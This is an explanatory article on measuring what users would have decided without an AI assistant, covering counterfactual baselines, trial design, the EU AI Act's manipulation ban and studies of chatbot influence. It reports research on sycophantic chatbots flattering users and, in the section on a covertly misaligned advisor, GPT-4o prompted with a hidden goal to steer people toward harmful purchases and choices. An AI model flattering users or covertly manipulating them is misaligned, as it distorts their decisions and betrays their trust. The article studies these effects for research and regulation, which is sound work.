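# Measuring what a user would have decided without an AI assistant

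## What a counterfactual baseline is and why it cannot be observed

People now use AI assistants such as ChatGPT for many decisions, including which treatment to accept, whom to vote for, and whether to leave a job. To find out how much an assistant influenced a decision, researchers compare it with the decision the same person would have made without the assistant. That decision, or an average of such decisions over many people, is the *counterfactual baseline*. It cannot be observed because it never happened. Every study of influence must therefore substitute something observable, such as other people's decisions, an answer the same person gave earlier, or a statistical forecast. The measured influence can depend heavily on which substitute the researchers choose.

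The problem is much older than chatbots. Any claim that one thing caused another relies on this kind of comparison. Doctors testing a new drug, for example, must ask what would have happened to their patients without it.

### Potential decisions

Suppose a woman called Ruth dislikes her job. She talks to a chatbot about it most evenings for eight weeks, then resigns. Did the chatbot influence her decision?

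Let Y stand for her decision at the end of week eight, with Y = 1 if she resigns and Y = 0 if she stays. Ruth has two *potential decisions*, meaning the decisions she would make under each of two conditions, whether or not the condition occurs. Y(AI) is what she decides after eight weeks with the chatbot, and Y(no AI) is what she decides after the same eight weeks without it. The influence on Ruth is the difference:

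influence = Y(AI) − Y(no AI)

A value of 1 means that she resigned because of the chatbot, in that she would have stayed without it. A value of 0 means that she would have done the same thing without it. The value is −1 for someone whom the chatbot talked out of resigning.

Ruth used the chatbot, so we observe Y(AI) = 1 but not Y(no AI). More data about Ruth won't fill the gap. Her chat logs might show that the chatbot urged her to leave her job, but she might have left anyway. She might insist that she would never have dared without it, but that is her belief about Y(no AI), formed after eight weeks of discussing herself with the chatbot. She also can't repeat the eight weeks without it, because she would begin the second time having already been through the first and left her job.

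Before choosing a method, researchers also need to make the definition specific by stating their *estimand*, the exact quantity the study sets out to estimate. For cases like Ruth's, it could be the share of employed adults unhappy at work who would resign within eight weeks if researchers gave them the chatbot, minus the share who would resign in that time if researchers gave them nothing. Over a year instead of eight weeks, the effect may disappear if the chatbot only hastened resignations that were coming anyway. This estimand also measures the effect of being given the chatbot, which differs from the effect of using it because some people will never open it. Giving people nothing is only one possible *comparator*, the thing they get instead of the assistant. *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial* (Tappin, 2026) points out that the choice of comparator can change the sign of an effect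 as well as its size.

### What random assignment recovers

The influence on one person is out of reach, but researchers can estimate an average over many people. Here are four unhappy employees, with both potential decisions filled in as only an all-knowing observer could do it:

| | Y(AI) | Y(no AI) | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Omar | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ines | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Karl | 0 | 0 | 0 |

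The average influence is 0.25. A researcher who can't see this table gives the chatbot to two of the four people at random and keeps the other two as a *control group*, the people randomly assigned to the comparator. The researcher then subtracts the control group's resignation rate from the chatbot group's. The difference is 1 if Ruth and Omar get the chatbot, 0 if Ruth and either Ines or Karl get it, 0.5 if Omar and either Ines or Karl get it, and −0.5 if Ines and Karl get it. These six pairs are equally likely, and the average of their differences is 1.5/6, or 0.25, which equals the true average influence.

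The lottery works because it assigns people to groups without regard to their potential decisions, so on average the control group does what the chatbot group would have done without the chatbot. This is true only on average. None of the six draws gives exactly 0.25, and a single draw is reliably close to the truth only when the groups are large.

Without the lottery, the guarantee no longer holds, even for large groups. Ruth and Omar are the two who might resign, so they are probably also the two who would ask a chatbot about it. A researcher who compared people who chose to use the chatbot with people who didn't would then find a difference of 1, which is four times the true value. The result would be the same with ten thousand people of the same four types.

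Even a perfect trial can't show whether Ruth would have resigned without the chatbot. She and Omar look identical in the data because both had the chatbot and both resigned. The average also doesn't show how many people changed their decisions. An average influence of 5 in 100 could mean that the chatbot led five people to resign, or that it led thirty to resign and dissuaded twenty-five.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines an "AI evaluation RCT" as a randomized controlled trial that measures the causal effect of AI access or use on some outcome. It sets out 33 guidelines under five principles. Construct validity concerns whether the outcome measure captures what the trial is meant to measure. Internal validity concerns whether the AI caused the difference between the groups, and external validity concerns whether the result carries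 over to other people and settings. Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the statistical evidence is strong enough to support the claim. The fifth principle is transparency, so that others can check and repeat the work.

Internal validity matters most for estimating what users would have decided without the chatbot, and the paper lists several ways a trial can lose it even after proper random assignment. People in the control group may secretly use a chatbot. If two in five of them did, and it affected them as it affected everyone else, a true difference of 5 points would be measured as 3. People with the chatbot may also pass its advice to colleagues in the control group, a kind of *spillover*. The developer may update the model halfway through the trial. The paper's remedies include monitoring which tools people use, fixing the model version, and randomizing whole teams or classes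 where members affect one another.

They wrote mainly about human performance on tasks such as coding or diagnosis, where some answers are better than others. A decision to resign cannot be checked against a correct answer, so a trial can show that a chatbot moved people towards resigning without showing whether that was good for them.

### Two meanings of "baseline"

Researchers use "baseline" to mean either a measurement taken before people start using the assistant or the result in the control group. Confusing the two can produce badly wrong numbers.

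Suppose 100 people are about to start using the chatbot, and 40 of them already plan to resign. Eight weeks later, 55 plan to resign, a rise of 15 points. Suppose also that in a comparable group of 100 people without the chatbot, the number rises from 40 to 50 over the same eight weeks, perhaps because the annual bonus was paid or rival firms began hiring. The chatbot's influence is then 55 − 50 = 5 points rather than 15, because the other 10 would have happened anyway.

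Only the control group's 50 estimates the average of Y(no AI). The 40 measured beforehand would do so only if nothing else could have changed anyone's mind during the eight weeks. A before-and-after comparison can also understate the influence. If the non-users had dropped from 40 to 30 while the users stayed at 40, the comparison would show no change, although the influence would be 10 points. Measuring people beforehand is still useful because it lets researchers check that the two groups started out alike and usually makes the estimate more precise.

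A difference of 5 points between groups of 100 could also easily arise by chance. Its standard error is about 7 points, which puts the 95% confidence interval at roughly −9 to +19. A trial needs about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter level of 0.5% for novel causal claims, which raises the number to about 2,650.

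### Long use, solicited advice and preference drift

Ruth used the chatbot for eight weeks, which creates problems that a half-hour experiment lacks. Over eight weeks, some people drop out of a study, which is called *attrition*. If those who resign are too busy job-hunting to answer the final survey, the groups created by the lottery are no longer comparable. Each conversation also changes the user, so what happens on the fortieth evening depends on the previous thirty-nine.

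She also asked for the advice. A researcher can send advice about resigning to a random half of a sample, but most recipients would never have sought it, and their reactions may not predict well how people who do seek it would react. People who receive *solicited advice* have chosen when to ask for it, often when they are already leaning one way.

What Ruth wanted from work may also have been changing all along. *Preference drift* is change over time in what a person wants, from any cause, and *induced drift* is the part that would not have occurred without the assistant. If plans to resign track what people want, the 100 users drifted by 15 points, and the chatbot induced 5 of those points. If we treat someone's wishes in week one as their real ones, we attribute every later change of mind to the chatbot.

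Researchers have tried four kinds of study design to estimate the missing decision. Randomized trials estimate it from a control group. Experiments with an *elicited prior* use the belief, leaning or choice that each person states before receiving the advice. Studies with a *holdout cohort* keep some people off a tool, or take it away from them, while others continue to use it. In panel studies and statistical models, researchers measure the same people repeatedly, or model how their preferences would otherwise have changed, without assigning them to conditions, and attribute the remaining change to the assistant.

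### The comparison in Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act

European law already contains a counterfactual test. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act (text on artificialintelligenceact.eu) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. Companies that breach it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

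In the notation above, Y(AI) has to differ from Y(otherwise), but the article does not define "otherwise". The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, offer some help, though they do not bind the courts and they use two different baselines. In the passage on manipulative techniques, the baseline is what people would have decided if nobody had subjected them to the technique, which suggests the same chatbot without the manipulation. In the passage on deception, it is how they would have behaved without exposure to the interaction with the AI system or to the deceptive content, and the first of these alternatives suggests no chatbot at all.

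The two baselines can give different results. Suppose 55 of 100 users resign after talking to a manipulative chatbot, 45 would have resigned after talking to an honest version of it, and 55 would have resigned with no chatbot. The manipulation accounts for 10 resignations if the baseline is the honest version, and none if the baseline is no chatbot. The Commission gives no rule for choosing between them. Tappin goes further, finding that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify a baseline. This slightly understates what those two passages offer, but it seems right in practice.

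The Commission is more definite about proof, and requires much less of it than a scientist would. Borrowing from EU consumer law, it holds that an authority need not show that anyone's behaviour actually changed. There must always be a plausible causal link and sufficient indication that the technique is likely to distort behaviour or capable of doing so. The authority may draw on scientific methods and information about the system's real-life impact. Minor influence and lawful persuasion do not count. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats the causal link as a fifth condition in addition to the Commission's official four, and judges the overall threshold to be high and in places "highly subjective".

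In deciding whose decision counts, authorities should normally consider the "average" individual in the group that the system targets, which is not the average that a trial estimates. In consumer law, the average consumer is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. The European Commission notes that this test is not statistical, so nobody has to prove that some percentage of people decided differently. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the directive behind this standard with a regulation that keeps the directive's substance. Where manipulation is too personalised for the average individual to be a useful guide, authorities may examine specific people instead, but they cannot observe what those people would otherwise have decided, just as nobody can for Ruth. One of the Commission's examples is a well-being chatbot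 that leads "certain users" to exercise without rest or water, which they would not otherwise have done. The ban could still apply to such a product even if a trial found an average effect close to zero.

The guidelines come closest to addressing preference drift in a passage on outside causes. Changes in behaviour don't count if they result from factors outside the system that its provider could neither control nor reasonably foresee, such as a user becoming depressed because of events in their personal life. On that reading, the 10 points that the non-users moved on their own should not count against the chatbot's maker. The Commission does not explain how an authority would estimate those 10 points without a control group. By mid-2026, Tappin knew of no major enforcement case in which an authority had needed to make such an estimate.

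## Flattering AI compared with a critical AI and with no AI

The European Commission's guidelines leave open whether to compare a manipulative chatbot with an honest one or with no chatbot at all. Researchers face much the same choice when they study *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI models to agree with and flatter their users. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared flattering AI with critical AI and concluded that flattery distorts people's judgement. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared flattering AI with no AI and found that flattering AI drew people away from the choices they were already leaning towards. These findings don't contradict each other, because the two studies answer different questions.

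### Flattering AI against critical AI

For their main experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked 1,713 people in the US whether they had been through something very similar to one of four everyday conflicts, such as leaving a sibling out of a party or going to an ex's art show without telling a partner. They kept those who had, except for a few who failed an attention check, which left 800. Each participant discussed their own conflict over eight turns with either a flattering or a critical version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, assigned at random.

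The preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains the exact instructions. The researchers told the flattering version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the critical version to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both versions had to stay polite, and neither could suggest a step such as apologising unless the user asked about it.

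Afterwards, people rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how much they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26). They were also 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship (0.22 to 0.75) and more eager to use the same model again. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict and read a single reply. The differences in how right people felt were larger in these experiments, at 2.07 and 1.55 points. When people wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, 50% of the flattered group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the criticised group.

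The difference of 1.03 points is the sum of two influences:

Y(flattering) − Y(critical) = [Y(flattering) − Y(no AI)] + [Y(no AI) − Y(critical)]

The experiment measures only the difference between the flattering and critical versions. Flattery may have made people feel 0.9 points more right than they would have felt alone, and criticism 0.13 points less right. Or flattery may have added 0.13 points and criticism subtracted 0.9. Both versions may even have lowered people's confidence that they were right, with the critical one lowering it much more. Cheng and colleagues list the lack of a neutral condition among their limitations, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. They also suggest that uncritical affirmation may leave users worse off than if they had never sought advice, but they could not test this because everyone in their experiments received advice.

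*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) gives a hint about how the total divides. It reports an experiment with 1,099 people that compared a flattering AI with a neutral one, using a second pass of the model to strip validating language from the neutral replies. After a single conversation, the flattering AI had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. So the critical AI may account for a good part of the 1.03 points. This is weak evidence, because blaming someone else is not quite the same as thinking oneself right.

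The flattering AI in the comparison is realistic, but an AI instructed to condemn its user is much rarer. When the researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same conversations without the special instructions, these models endorsed users' actions about as often as the flattering AI did.

### Flattering AI against no AI

In March 2026 Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,510 US adults each work through ten of 30 decision tasks, most of them for real money. The tasks included sharing $3 with a stranger, investing in a fund, and forecasting a company's earnings. After reading a task, people said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". For each task, they were then randomly assigned no chat, a chat with an AI prompted to resemble ChatGPT, or a chat with a more sycophantic AI prompted to help them feel confident in their leaning.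 The chats lasted about three minutes. Then people made their final decision.

Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, with 62% of the arguments it raised favouring the user's leaning. The researchers also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. All of them favoured the user's leaning on average, though about three quarters did so less than the chatbot in the experiment.

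To find out whether chatting pushed people further the way they already leaned, Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions:

gap = average choice of people leaning up − average choice of people leaning down

"Up" means towards the higher end of the task's scale, such as sending more money. They estimated the change in the gap with a regression:

choice = α + β₀·(leaning up) + β₁·(chat and leaning up) + β₂·(chat and leaning down) + error

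Each bracket equals 1 if the description fits the person and 0 if it doesn't. β₀ is the gap without a chat. β₁ is how far the chat moved people who leaned up, and β₂ is how far it moved people who leaned down, so the change in the gap is β₁ − β₂. If chatting entrenches people, β₁ is positive, β₂ is negative, and the gap widens. To put all 30 tasks on one scale, the researchers divided each task's choices by their standard deviation in the no-chat group.

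| | People leaning up (β₁) | People leaning down (β₂) | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | −0.113 | +0.103 | −0.216 |
| More sycophantic chat | −0.012 | +0.021 | −0.033 |

The ordinary chatbot moved both groups towards each other, closing about a fifth of the gap of 1.03 standard deviations found without a chat. The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap roughly unchanged, and the change of −0.033 could easily be chance.

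The extra flattery cancelled most of the narrowing. If the researchers had left out the no-chat group and compared only their two chatbots, they would have found that the more sycophantic one widened the gap by 0.18 standard deviations (−0.033 + 0.216). They might well have reported that flattery pushes people towards extremes.

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment, including its no-chat group, to 249 researchers, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science, and 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap. Only 2.4% predicted both that the chat would narrow the gap and that more sycophancy would weaken this effect. The questionnaire mentioned sycophancy before asking for predictions, which may have exaggerated the experts' error. Many of them may also have pictured a neutral adviser, rather than no chat, as the alternative.

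The flattering AI probably moderated people's views because it also gave them information. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chat made people's answers more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. The gap narrowed more in conversations where the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing arguments or more objective facts, although these are only correlations. Conlon and Schwardmann suspect that people expect an AI to flatter them and discount what it tells them accordingly. This would fit their finding that the gap narrowed more among people who used AI at least weekly.

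Some of the 0.22 narrowing could come from people choosing more randomly after a chat, which would also narrow the gap in the three tasks that offered only two options. When the researchers replaced those choices with people's certainty about which option was best, and adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the narrowing fell to 0.13. The gap also does not reflect any shift that both groups share. If a chatbot persuaded everyone to send the stranger 50 cents more, it would influence every decision without changing the gap.

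The two experiments also differ in the kinds of decisions they studied. Deciding how much of $3 to give a stranger is very different from deciding whether to apologise to your sister. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that the narrowing was weaker in tasks with a moral side, but they accept that flattery may entrench people in matters closer to their identity. Nobody has measured whether the people whom Cheng's flattering AI reassured would have been just as sure of themselves without it, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they would have been.

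### The same chatbot, judged both ways

Suppose researchers ask employees like Ruth, all unhappy at work, which way they are leaning. A third of them then think it over alone, a third talk to a flattering AI, and a third talk to a critical AI. Finally, everyone rates from 0 to 100 how likely they are to resign. These are invented averages:

| | Leaning towards resigning | Leaning towards staying | Gap |
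|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| Flattering AI | 61 | 38 | 23 |
| Critical AI | 57 | 43 | 14 |

The flattering AI narrows the gap by 7 points compared with no AI, but widens it by 9 points compared with the critical AI. Both calculations use the same row for the flattering AI, with the same conversations, users and user ratings.

Both numbers are correct. The 7 matters to an employee deciding whether to use the chatbot or think it over alone, and the 9 to a company deciding which of the two chatbots to release. Knowing one number isn't enough to work out the other.

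### What chatbot use replaces

Tappin argues that to learn how chatbots affect society, researchers should compare using a chatbot with what people would otherwise have done. After an argument with a partner, someone might have confided in a friend or brooded alone, but would rarely have consulted an AI instructed to condemn them.

Friends can flatter too, perhaps more than chatbots do. Cheng and colleagues reported that AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but as Tappin points out, the humans were strangers on Reddit and newspaper advice columnists. On general advice questions, counting only replies that took an explicit stance, the human replies endorsed the asker's actions 39% of the time and the AI models averaged 87%. For posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the researchers picked only posts that the forum had condemned, which set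 the human rate at zero. A friend who has heard only your side could easily be more supportive than the humans in these comparisons.

Tappin finds that results depend on the comparator in other areas too. In one experiment on loneliness, 15 minutes with GPT-3 helped about as much as 15 minutes with an anonymous stranger online, while watching YouTube or sitting with one's thoughts didn't help. In studies of what people believe about crime and vaccines, ChatGPT users were better informed than people who had looked nothing up, but no better informed than people who had searched the web. Therabot, a therapy chatbot, did well over four weeks compared with a waiting list, but being on a waiting list may itself make patients feel worse, which would exaggerate the chatbot's benefit.

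Tappin's comparator is hard to fault as a definition but difficult to apply in a study, because AI replaces different things for different people. Some would otherwise have called a friend, while others may have had nobody to talk to. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) describes AI companions as appealing to people who find human contact exhausting, unavailable or too risky. The title of *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots for personal advice, also suggests that some users have no human alternative.

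In the resignation example, suppose half of the flattering AI's users would otherwise have decided alone, with a gap of 30. The other half would have asked a blunt friend, who narrows the gap to 14, as the critical AI does. If the two halves are otherwise alike, the flattering AI, with its gap of 23, narrows the gap by 7 points in the first half and widens it by 9 in the second. These effects nearly cancel, so the overall gap is only 1 point wider than the baseline of 22.

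A chatbot may also add to other advice without replacing it. Ruth could ask the chatbot at midnight and her sister the next day. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 592 people to name someone they would normally go to with a problem, then had them discuss the problem with a flattering or a neutral AI. The flattered group felt more strongly that they had already talked it through enough, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, so some of them may have skipped talking to the person they named. In a separate three-week trial, the same researchers found no significant difference between users of the flattering AI and users of the neutral one in the time they spent with others. This comparison doesn't show whether using AI at all takes time away from friends.

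Data on replacement is also poor. Digital records miss whatever people would have done offline, as Tappin says, and people's reports of their intentions or past can be unreliable. The questionnaire for *I had nobody to turn to* includes a question about what led people to a chatbot "rather than another resource". That's a sensible question, but someone who answers that the chatbot was free and available at any hour hasn't told us what they would have done without it. Asking them directly would help only so far, because nobody can observe what Ruth would have done instead of opening the chatbot.

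As people use chatbots more, what they would do without one may come to differ from what they would have done before they started. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather talk about an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose an AI next time, including those who had asked for a human. In a further 28-day study of 981 people, run with OpenAI, daily conversations shifted their preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal.

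Other people's habits change too. Tappin imagines that the friend you would have called is busy with their own bot. Suppose this raises the share of employees who would otherwise decide alone from a half to four fifths. The baseline gap then rises from 22 to 26.8. The gap with the flattering AI is still 23, but the AI looks more moderating than before because its users have fewer friends to ask, and it now narrows the gap by 3.8 points.

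"What would have happened otherwise" can therefore mean what Ruth would do tonight if her chatbot went offline, or what she would do if chatbots had never caught on. Tappin's question about society seems to require the second comparison. An ordinary trial can't provide it, because people in the control group still live in a world with chatbots, and their friends are as distracted as everyone else's.

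### Choosing a comparator

Comparing a flattering AI with another AI is more useful than comparing it with no AI when someone has to choose between versions. A developer adjusting a model's tone makes this choice, and an authority applying the Commission's passage on manipulative techniques needs the same kind of comparison. The other version should be one that a company might release. The neutral AI that Ibrahim and colleagues used comes closer to this than an AI instructed to condemn. In their three-week trial of 1,364 people, users of the flattering AI were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). A developer could act on that result without knowing how either group compares with people who never use AI.

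No advice is the better comparator when the question is whether consulting an AI changes decisions at all, or when people would otherwise have decided alone. Its meaning in practice depends on how long the study lasts. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their no-chat group straight to the decision. Ibrahim and colleagues gave their no-AI group nothing to do for the three weeks between the first and last surveys, so its members presumably carried on as usual, talking to friends and in some cases to their own chatbots. Over a period that long, people who get nothing from the researchers find their own alternatives. This brings the group close to Tappin's comparator, and the researchers don't need to know what those alternatives are.

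Any claim that people should or shouldn't take their problems to an AI instead of a person needs a comparison with human advisers. In an article from Stanford (2026), Cheng advised against using AI as a substitute for people in such matters. That may be wise, but it doesn't follow from the experiments, because no participant received advice from a person. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the AI's reply, and flattery affected them just as much. This tested the effect of labeling the advice as human, but a real friend might have given quite different advice.

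Shi and colleagues did compare an AI with human listeners. In their experiments, both had the same instructions to be supportive, and participants rated the AI as better only if they had chosen it beforehand. The listeners were strangers, though, and participants rated the conversation, not any decision that followed from it.

For someone like Ruth, the human comparator would be the particular person she'd have gone to. A trial could ask all participants to name that person at the start, as Ibrahim and colleagues did, and then randomly assign half to consult that person and half to use the chatbot. For participants with nobody to name, the comparator would be deciding alone.

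## Experiments that ask for a decision before and after advice

Researchers can also use the answer a person gave a few minutes earlier, before getting advice, as a stand-in for what they would have decided without it. They describe a choice, ask people what they would do, give them advice and ask again. Psychologists call this the *judge–advisor* design because one party (the judge) makes the decision and the other only recommends. The judge's first answer is the elicited prior. Researchers who use it as the counterfactual baseline attribute any change from it to the advice.

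Asking people for a decision before and after advice seems to measure the advice's influence on each individual, which no control group can do. But like any measurement taken beforehand, the first answer equals Y(no AI) only if nothing except the advice could have changed it.

### Weight on advice

The usual measure is *weight on advice*:

weight on advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

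Suppose someone with $100 plans to invest $40, an advisor recommends $80, and the person then invests $60. The weight is (60 − 40)/(80 − 40) = 0.5, so they moved halfway to the advice. The weight would be 0 if they had ignored the advice and 1 if they had adopted it. An average of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway, or that half the people adopted the advice and the other half ignored it.

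When the advice equals the first answer, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero. If researchers drop those cases, they lose everyone whose opinion the advice confirmed, which is a serious loss when the chatbot tends to flatter users. Suppose Ruth puts her chance of resigning at 60%, the chatbot agrees, and she stays at 60%, but without the chatbot she would have lowered it to 45%. The chatbot's influence is 15 points, but her answer hasn't changed and the weight can't be computed.

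Advice very close to the first answer also causes problems. Someone who starts at 79, hears 80 and ends at 85 gets a weight of 6, and a few such cases can dominate an average. One remedy is to limit the weights to between 0 and 1. *Under what influence*, by Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, lists another version of the formula among existing measures. This version takes the absolute value of the numerator and the denominator, so a person who starts at 40, hears 80 and moves away to 20 scores 0.5 instead of −0.5, the same as someone who moved halfway towards the advice.

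Both versions can also show influence when there is none. For example, people who start at 40 and hear 80 might change their answers by 10 points when asked again, half of them up and half down, even though the advice has no effect. Their weights are +0.25 and −0.25, which correctly average zero. Setting negative weights to zero raises the average to 0.125, and taking absolute values raises it to 0.25.

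### Investment advice from humans and AI

*Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026) describes three experiments, published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, that used the judge–advisor design with more than 1,250 people. Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, first asked participants whether they would rather get financial advice from a human or an AI, and most chose the human. Participants then studied some investments, provisionally decided how much to invest, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI advisor, and could change the amount. They stood to gain or lose real money.

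In all three experiments, people gave the AI's advice about as much weight as the human's. In one experiment, people who trusted AI less had a stronger preference for a human advisor, but the AI's advice changed their decisions no less than it changed other people's.

*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023), a poster on two such experiments, probably two of the three, gives more detail. In the first experiment, 138 participants made investment decisions over 32 rounds, and their average weight on advice was 0.43. Their average preference was about 57 on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), so the typical participant only mildly favoured humans. People with strong preferences gave more weight to the advisor they preferred. The second experiment, with 578 people, repeated these results. A mild dislike of AI therefore seems to offer little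 protection from its advice, though I would not extend this conclusion to people who strongly dislike it.

Musso and Kappes assigned the advisors at random, so the comparison between human and AI advice is sound. The 0.43 shift towards the advice is harder to interpret because everyone received advice. If people would have moved 0.2 of the way towards it just by reconsidering, the two kinds of advice would still be equally influential, but only about half as influential as they appear.

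### A covertly misaligned advisor

For the preprint *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people three scenarios each, about either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a fight with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included a product that didn't exist and one with a costly subscription.

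Participants rated all four options on a ten-point scale, talked to an advisor built on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three advisors. The neutral one tried to help. The second had a hidden goal, set in its instructions as a score of 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two, and 0 for the good one. The third had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics.

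The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the final version in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the misaligned advisors multiplied the odds of preferring the inferior option by roughly five to eight. Preferences shifted by up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems. The added tactics made no reliable difference. Most people still called the misaligned advisors helpful, including 87% of those who discussed purchases with the second advisor.

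The researchers measured these effects against the neutral group, so they didn't need the first ratings as a baseline. The first ratings confirmed that the groups had started out alike and let the researchers see who switched from what to what.

The neutral group also shows that the first ratings would have been misleading on their own. In the emotional scenarios, 12.8% of its decisions shifted to a harmful option. For purchases, the figure is 28.3% in the preprint's results and 35.8% in its abstract. A researcher who had only this group might have concluded that a well-meaning advisor had harmed a sizable share of its users. Sabour and colleagues suggest that biases in the model may have caused these shifts, but people may also have changed their minds about four unfamiliar products without the model's influence. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because nobody rated the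 options twice without advice.

It also does not show how the misaligned advisors compare with no advisor. The neutral advisor moved people to the good option in 31.7% of purchase decisions, compared with about 5% for the misaligned advisors. Some of the gap between the groups is therefore help that the misled users didn't get, rather than harm done to them.

### Effects of being asked

Stating an answer can commit people to it. Someone who has just typed "$40" may feel foolish typing "$80" two minutes later, and so may resist advice they would have taken if nobody had asked for their answer first. The measured influence of the advice is then too small.

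Campagner and colleagues found a pattern among doctors that may reflect commitment to a first answer. They analysed over 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians who gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's opinion and then gave a final diagnosis. For MRI scans they reported a "self-anchoring" score of 6.94. The score is a ratio of odds that compares how often clinicians kept a wrong diagnosis despite correct advice with how often they switched to the right one. A score of 1 would mean that the two were equally common, so these clinicians mostly kept their wrong diagnoses. But they may have done so because they trusted their own reading of the scans more than the AI's, not because they had already given an answer. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need a comparison group of clinicians who saw the AI's opinion without first giving their own.

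Asking people for an opinion can also make them form one they didn't have. Sabour's participants rated unbranded products for an imaginary shopper, so they can hardly have had a view before the researchers asked for one. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Many people have never thought about this. If they pick "morning" because the form requires an answer, then pick "evening" after a chat, the chatbot has helped them form an opinion more than it has changed one.

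Asking about a decision like Ruth's might itself change the decision. An employee who grumbles about work but has never considered leaving may start to consider it when a survey asks how likely she is to resign. If the researchers then attribute the change in her second answer to the chatbot, they overestimate its influence.

### Regression to the mean

People's answers vary a little from one occasion to the next, even when their views don't. Those who give an extreme answer are more likely than others to have been having an extreme moment, so on average they give a milder answer when asked again. This is *regression to the mean*. In a simple model where the average answer stays the same,

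expected second answer = average + r × (first answer − average)

where r is the correlation between the two answers. If the average is 50 and r is 0.8, people who first say 90 will say 82 on average the second time, and people who first say 10 will say 18. Nobody has persuaded them of anything.

Shifts caused by regression to the mean cancel out in a whole sample, but they bias the results when researchers select people by their first answers or when the advice depends on those answers. The model in Tomaino's studies argued for the opposite of whatever each person had first said, so regression would pull people with extreme views in the same direction as the arguments. Tomaino's main finding was that people argued less and changed their minds more when they believed they were talking to an AI than when they believed they were talking to a person, although an AI wrote all the replies. Regression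 should affect both groups about equally, so it shouldn't explain this difference. It could still inflate the measured persuasion within each group.

Weight on advice has the same weakness when the advice lies near the average answer. Someone who first says 90, hears 50 and then says 82 has a weight of 8/40, or 0.2, as does someone who hears 50 and goes from 10 to 18. The expected weight is 1 − r, even if people never read the advice.

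A related problem affects findings about who is easiest to influence. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, had 240 people rank three anonymous pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking fixed in advance, and rank them again. People who started further from the AI's ranking moved further towards it. But people who already agreed with the AI could not move closer, and the same pattern would appear if everyone had ignored the AI and picked a second ranking at random. If we measure distance by the number of pairs of stocks that two rankings put in opposite order, it runs from 0 to 3, and a random ranking is 1.5 away on average. People who began at 3 would therefore end up 1.5 closer to the AI's ranking on average, and people who began at 0 would end up 1.5 further away.

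The study's main comparison avoids this because it is between randomized groups. When the AI fitted its arguments to a person's values and circumstances, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it didn't. The tailoring accounts for the difference of about 24 percentage points. It is unknown how many of the 35.0% would have changed their ranking without talking to an AI.

### Second thoughts without advice

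People also reconsider for good reasons, such as noticing a detail they had missed or remembering last month's rent. Unlike regression to the mean, such reconsideration can move the whole group in one direction.

The investors in the earlier example start at $40, receive advice of $80 and end at $60. If similar people who get no advice move from $40 to $48 when asked again, then $8 of the advised investors' $20 increase would have happened anyway, and only $12 is due to the advice.

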